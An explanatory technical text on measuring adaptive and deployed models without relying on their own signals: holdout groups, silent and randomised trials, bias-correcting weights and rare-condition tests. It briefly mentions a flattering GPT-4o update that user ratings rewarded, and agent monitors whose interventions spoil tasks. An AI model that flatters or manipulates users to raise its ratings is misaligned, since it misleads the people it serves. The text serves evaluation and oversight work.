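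A confidence sequence remains valid even if the analyst checks the results at any time and stops for any reason. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) constructs such sequences for bandit logs with few assumptions. The intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. For normally distributed data, one standard construction is about 1.55 times as wide even at the sample size where it works best, so it needs about 2.4 times as much data for the same precision.

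None of these corrections can replace missing data, and a learner with low regret collects little data on the options it rejects. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) cites research on this trade-off between regret and precision. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the learner tried the worse option about 690 times in a million rounds. Even under ideal conditions, a 95% interval for that option's success rate would extend 3.7 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

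### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a learner selects examples from a large unlabelled pool for people to label. It favours informative examples, which tend to be difficult, so its average loss on the labelled examples is usually too high. Most of the signals in earlier sections, by contrast, looked too good.

Suppose a pool contains 90 easy images with a loss of 0.1 and ten hard ones with a loss of 2, so the average loss is 0.29. If the learner picks a hard image half the time, the expected loss on its first pick is 1.05. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, correct this with weights. If the learner labels M of N examples and picks the m-th with probability q_m from those that remain, its weight is

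1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1].

For a single pick, the weight is 1/(Nq_1). Each hard image has a 5% chance of being picked and a weight of 0.2, and each easy one has a 0.56% chance and a weight of 1.8. The expected weighted loss is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.29, which equals the average loss over all the images. If the learner picks uniformly at random, all weights are 1.

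As with the robot, every unlabelled example must have some chance of being picked. A learner that normally picks the highest-ranked example can meet this condition by occasionally picking one at random.

Farquhar and colleagues found that training with these weights improved linear regression but made neural networks slightly worse at recognising handwritten digits. They attribute this to two biases that had partly cancelled out. Overfitting made the networks' loss on their training examples too low, while the choice of hard examples made it too high. The weights removed only the second bias. The researchers recommend them mainly for evaluating a finished model, where they take little effort and usually help.

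### Holdout groups

When predictions change outcomes, the most direct way to find out what would happen without them is to withhold them from some people. A holdout group is a randomly chosen part of the population for whom nobody sees the model's output. (It is different from a held-out part of the log, which contains people whom the model has already affected.)

This matters for SPARRA, a model in Scotland's health service that estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates these risks every month for almost the whole population, and general practitioners (GPs) can use them to decide who needs extra care. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) presents version 4, which was developed from the records of about 4.8 million people. Version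 4's list of the 50,000 people most at risk included about 4,000 more who were later admitted or died than version 3's list did.

But GPs had access to version 3 when these data were recorded. If their extra care cut a group's risk from 50% to 30%, version 4 learned 30%. Replacing version 3 with version 4 could then end the care that kept the risk low, as with the blood-pressure warnings.

Scotland had no holdout group, so Liley and colleagues couldn't measure the risk without version 3. They proposed giving GPs the higher of the two scores, which would be 50% in this example. This slightly worsens calibration and the ranking of patients by risk. It also can't correct a version 3 score that has become too high, for instance because treatment has improved.

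Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate how large a holdout group should be. Let N be the number of people, n the size of the group, k₁ the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on the group. The total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

A larger group improves the model but leaves more people without its help. If, for example, k₂(n) = c + a/n, the best group size is n = √(aN/(k₁ − c)). Quadrupling the population N therefore only doubles the best group size.

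Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. With 400,000 pregnancies between updates, one algorithm gave a group size of about 10,300 and another about 13,300, or roughly 3% of the women. The expected number of cases was almost the same for both, at 8,172 and 8,164. These figures rely partly on synthetic data, because the original records weren't public. The researchers advise making the group too large rather than too small, because expected harm rises faster below the best size than above it.

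Patients who were scored but not treated can't serve as the holdout group, because their doctors may have had good reasons not to treat them. Even a randomly chosen holdout group can be contaminated if doctors learn from the scores which kinds of patients to worry about and apply that knowledge to patients without scores.

Withholding a score can also harm people. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) say a holdout group could be acceptable for SPARRA, because the danger is rarely immediate and the score is only one of many things a GP considers. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for a condition that can kill quickly. They think even consent wouldn't justify a holdout group there, because such patients are too vulnerable to consent freely.

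Asking for consent also causes a statistical problem, because volunteers differ from other patients. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at random means neighbours get the same care, but care then depends on where people live. Chislett and colleagues argue that the alternatives also harm people, since a model that ages or learns from its own effects becomes inaccurate for everybody. Waiting to update the model can be reasonable for a time. In a test by Liley and colleagues, a model trained on data up to 2014 showed no significant loss of accuracy over the next three years, as long as it received up-to-date patient records.

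Developers may first want to know whether their model affects its data at all. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose replacing some of the model's predictions with a fixed pattern that assigns cases to classes regardless of the evidence and switches the classes at regular intervals. If cases of a certain kind become more common whenever they get a particular prediction, the predictions are probably the cause, because ordinary changes wouldn't follow the pattern.

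In simulations, the method could detect weaker effects when the intervals were longer, but it worked less well when more of the predictions came from the ordinary model. Its false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%, although the significance level was 1%. The method requires deliberately arbitrary predictions, which might be acceptable for a spam filter but not for a sepsis alarm.

### Silent trials and randomised trials

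In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about real cases as they arrive, but nobody sees the predictions. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a silent trial of 12 models at Stanford's hospitals. Whenever a doctor clicked to order certain laboratory tests, a model predicted the result. The models' accuracy differed from the estimates based on old records, so Corbin and colleagues recommend using silent trials to decide whether to deploy a model.

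Such differences can arise because old records include information that wasn't available at the time of prediction. For instance, a researcher might exclude patients who left the hospital within a day, but a live model has to make its predictions before anyone knows who will leave that soon. A silent trial, in which the model makes live predictions that nobody acts on, reveals such mistakes. It also serves as a holdout group that includes every patient, since the predictions can't influence the outcomes.

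For the same reason, a silent trial can't show whether the model would help. *Proactive Service Agents* cites research on an "intervention paradox" in AI agents, where good predictions of failure can lead to more failures. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks, and a monitor flags 30 tasks, including 15 of the 20 that would fail. The monitor's accuracy would look respectable in a silent trial. But if stepping in rescues a fifth of those 15 and spoils two fifths of the other 15 flagged tasks, the agent gains three successes and loses six.

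A randomised trial of deployment answers this second question by comparing outcomes between people or teams that get the model's output and others that don't. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales of a score similar to SPARRA. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which clinics start using the score one after another in random order until all of them use it.

When doctors see a warning only if a patient's risk exceeds a threshold, Corbin and colleagues suggest measuring the warning's effect by comparing patients just above the threshold with those just below it. This doesn't require withholding any warnings, but it measures the effect only near the threshold. The result of a randomised trial also applies only to the version of the model tested and the way people used it at the time.

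Randomisation doesn't fix a bad outcome measure, such as the user ratings in OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update. A trial of a medical score should therefore count deaths or admissions, not how often doctors accept its advice.

### Fixed tests from outside

Where people can define correct answers in advance, a fixed test set is much cheaper than a trial. The learner doesn't choose the questions or the answers, and successive versions are scored on the same task, so their scores are comparable. But the test gradually goes out of date. Liley and colleagues tested SPARRA on records that end in 2018, and they note that the Covid-19 pandemic may have changed the population since then.

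A test also loses its independence when developers use it to select models. If 100 models would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and their errors are independent, the best will score about 73.6% on a test with 1,000 questions. If the developers then build the next 100 models from that model and repeat the process, the test becomes part of the training loop, even if no model trains on its questions.

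*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* distinguishes adaptive data collection from this problem, in which the data are fixed and the analyst adapts. The simplest protection is a second test that nobody uses for selection. The test becomes less useful each time its result influences a decision, so developers have to replace it from time to time. Running a few old models on the new test lets them compare scores from before and after the change.

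### Visiting rare conditions on purpose

Suppose the robot meets a wet floor 30 times in a million steps and never falls. The other 999,970 steps provide no information about wet floors. If the robot fell on wet floors 9.5% of the time, and the visits were independent, the chance of 30 visits without a fall would be 0.905³⁰, or 5%. So at 95% confidence, the record can't rule out a failure rate of almost 10% on wet floors.

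To show that its fall rate on wet floors is below 1%, the robot would need 299 wet-floor visits without a fall, which would take about ten million ordinary steps. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such visits and 100 million steps. Wetting a test floor 3,000 times is tedious, but it is much faster than waiting for the robot to come across that many wet floors.

Deliberate tests measure how often the robot fails in each condition, but not how common the condition is. The overall failure rate is each condition's frequency times the failure rate in that condition, summed over all conditions. If 30 steps in a million are on wet floors and the robot falls on 1% of those steps, wet floors add 0.3 falls per million steps to the overall rate. The frequency of wet floors should be measured where the robot will work, not taken from the log of a robot that avoids them.

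The visits also have to be realistic and varied, because 30 trips over the same puddle in one night are closer to one test than to 30. Testers can sample only conditions they have thought of, so it helps to also search for failures that aren't on their list. For example, nobody had listed rings of stones as a test for KataGo before an attacker found them.

### Long runs and independent repeats

Some errors appear only in long runs. An adaptive controller's estimates may drift for weeks before they cause a burst, so testing a hundred fresh controllers for one day each would miss the problem.

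Other errors depend on early luck. If 5% of learners permanently drop the best option after a bad start, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem, however long it lasts. It takes 59 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. As with the GuanDan players, each run has to repeat the training as well as the final test.

Developers often have only one log, because a company can't easily launch the same learner many times. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) considers how to estimate the average reward that an adaptive learner would earn, including the variation between runs. Developers can build a simulator from the log and repeat the learning process as often as they like. However, the simulator contains no more information about rarely tried options than the log does.

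The table lists an outside measurement for each of the main signals.

| Own signal | Error it can hide | Measurement that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the learner's own log | Poor predictions for cases the log lacks | Loss on randomly chosen cases with known propensities |
| A controller's prediction error | Wrong parameters that fit the present inputs | Prediction error while a probing signal varies the inputs |
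| Average reward, or regret calculated from it | A good option that the learner dropped early | Random tries of every option, and independent repeats |
| Temporal-difference loss | Value estimates that are all too high | Discounted rewards added up over runs of the current policy |
| Accuracy or AUC after deployment | Outcomes that the predictions changed | A holdout group for accuracy, a randomised trial for benefit |
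| User ratings | Flattery or manipulation | Expert review and later outcomes for the same users |
| Confidence or majority-vote reward | Growing agreement on wrong answers | True answers for a random sample of questions |
| Win rate against earlier versions | A weakness that no version attacks | New opponents trained against a frozen copy |
| A long record without failures | A high failure rate in a rare condition | Many deliberate visits to that condition, counted separately |
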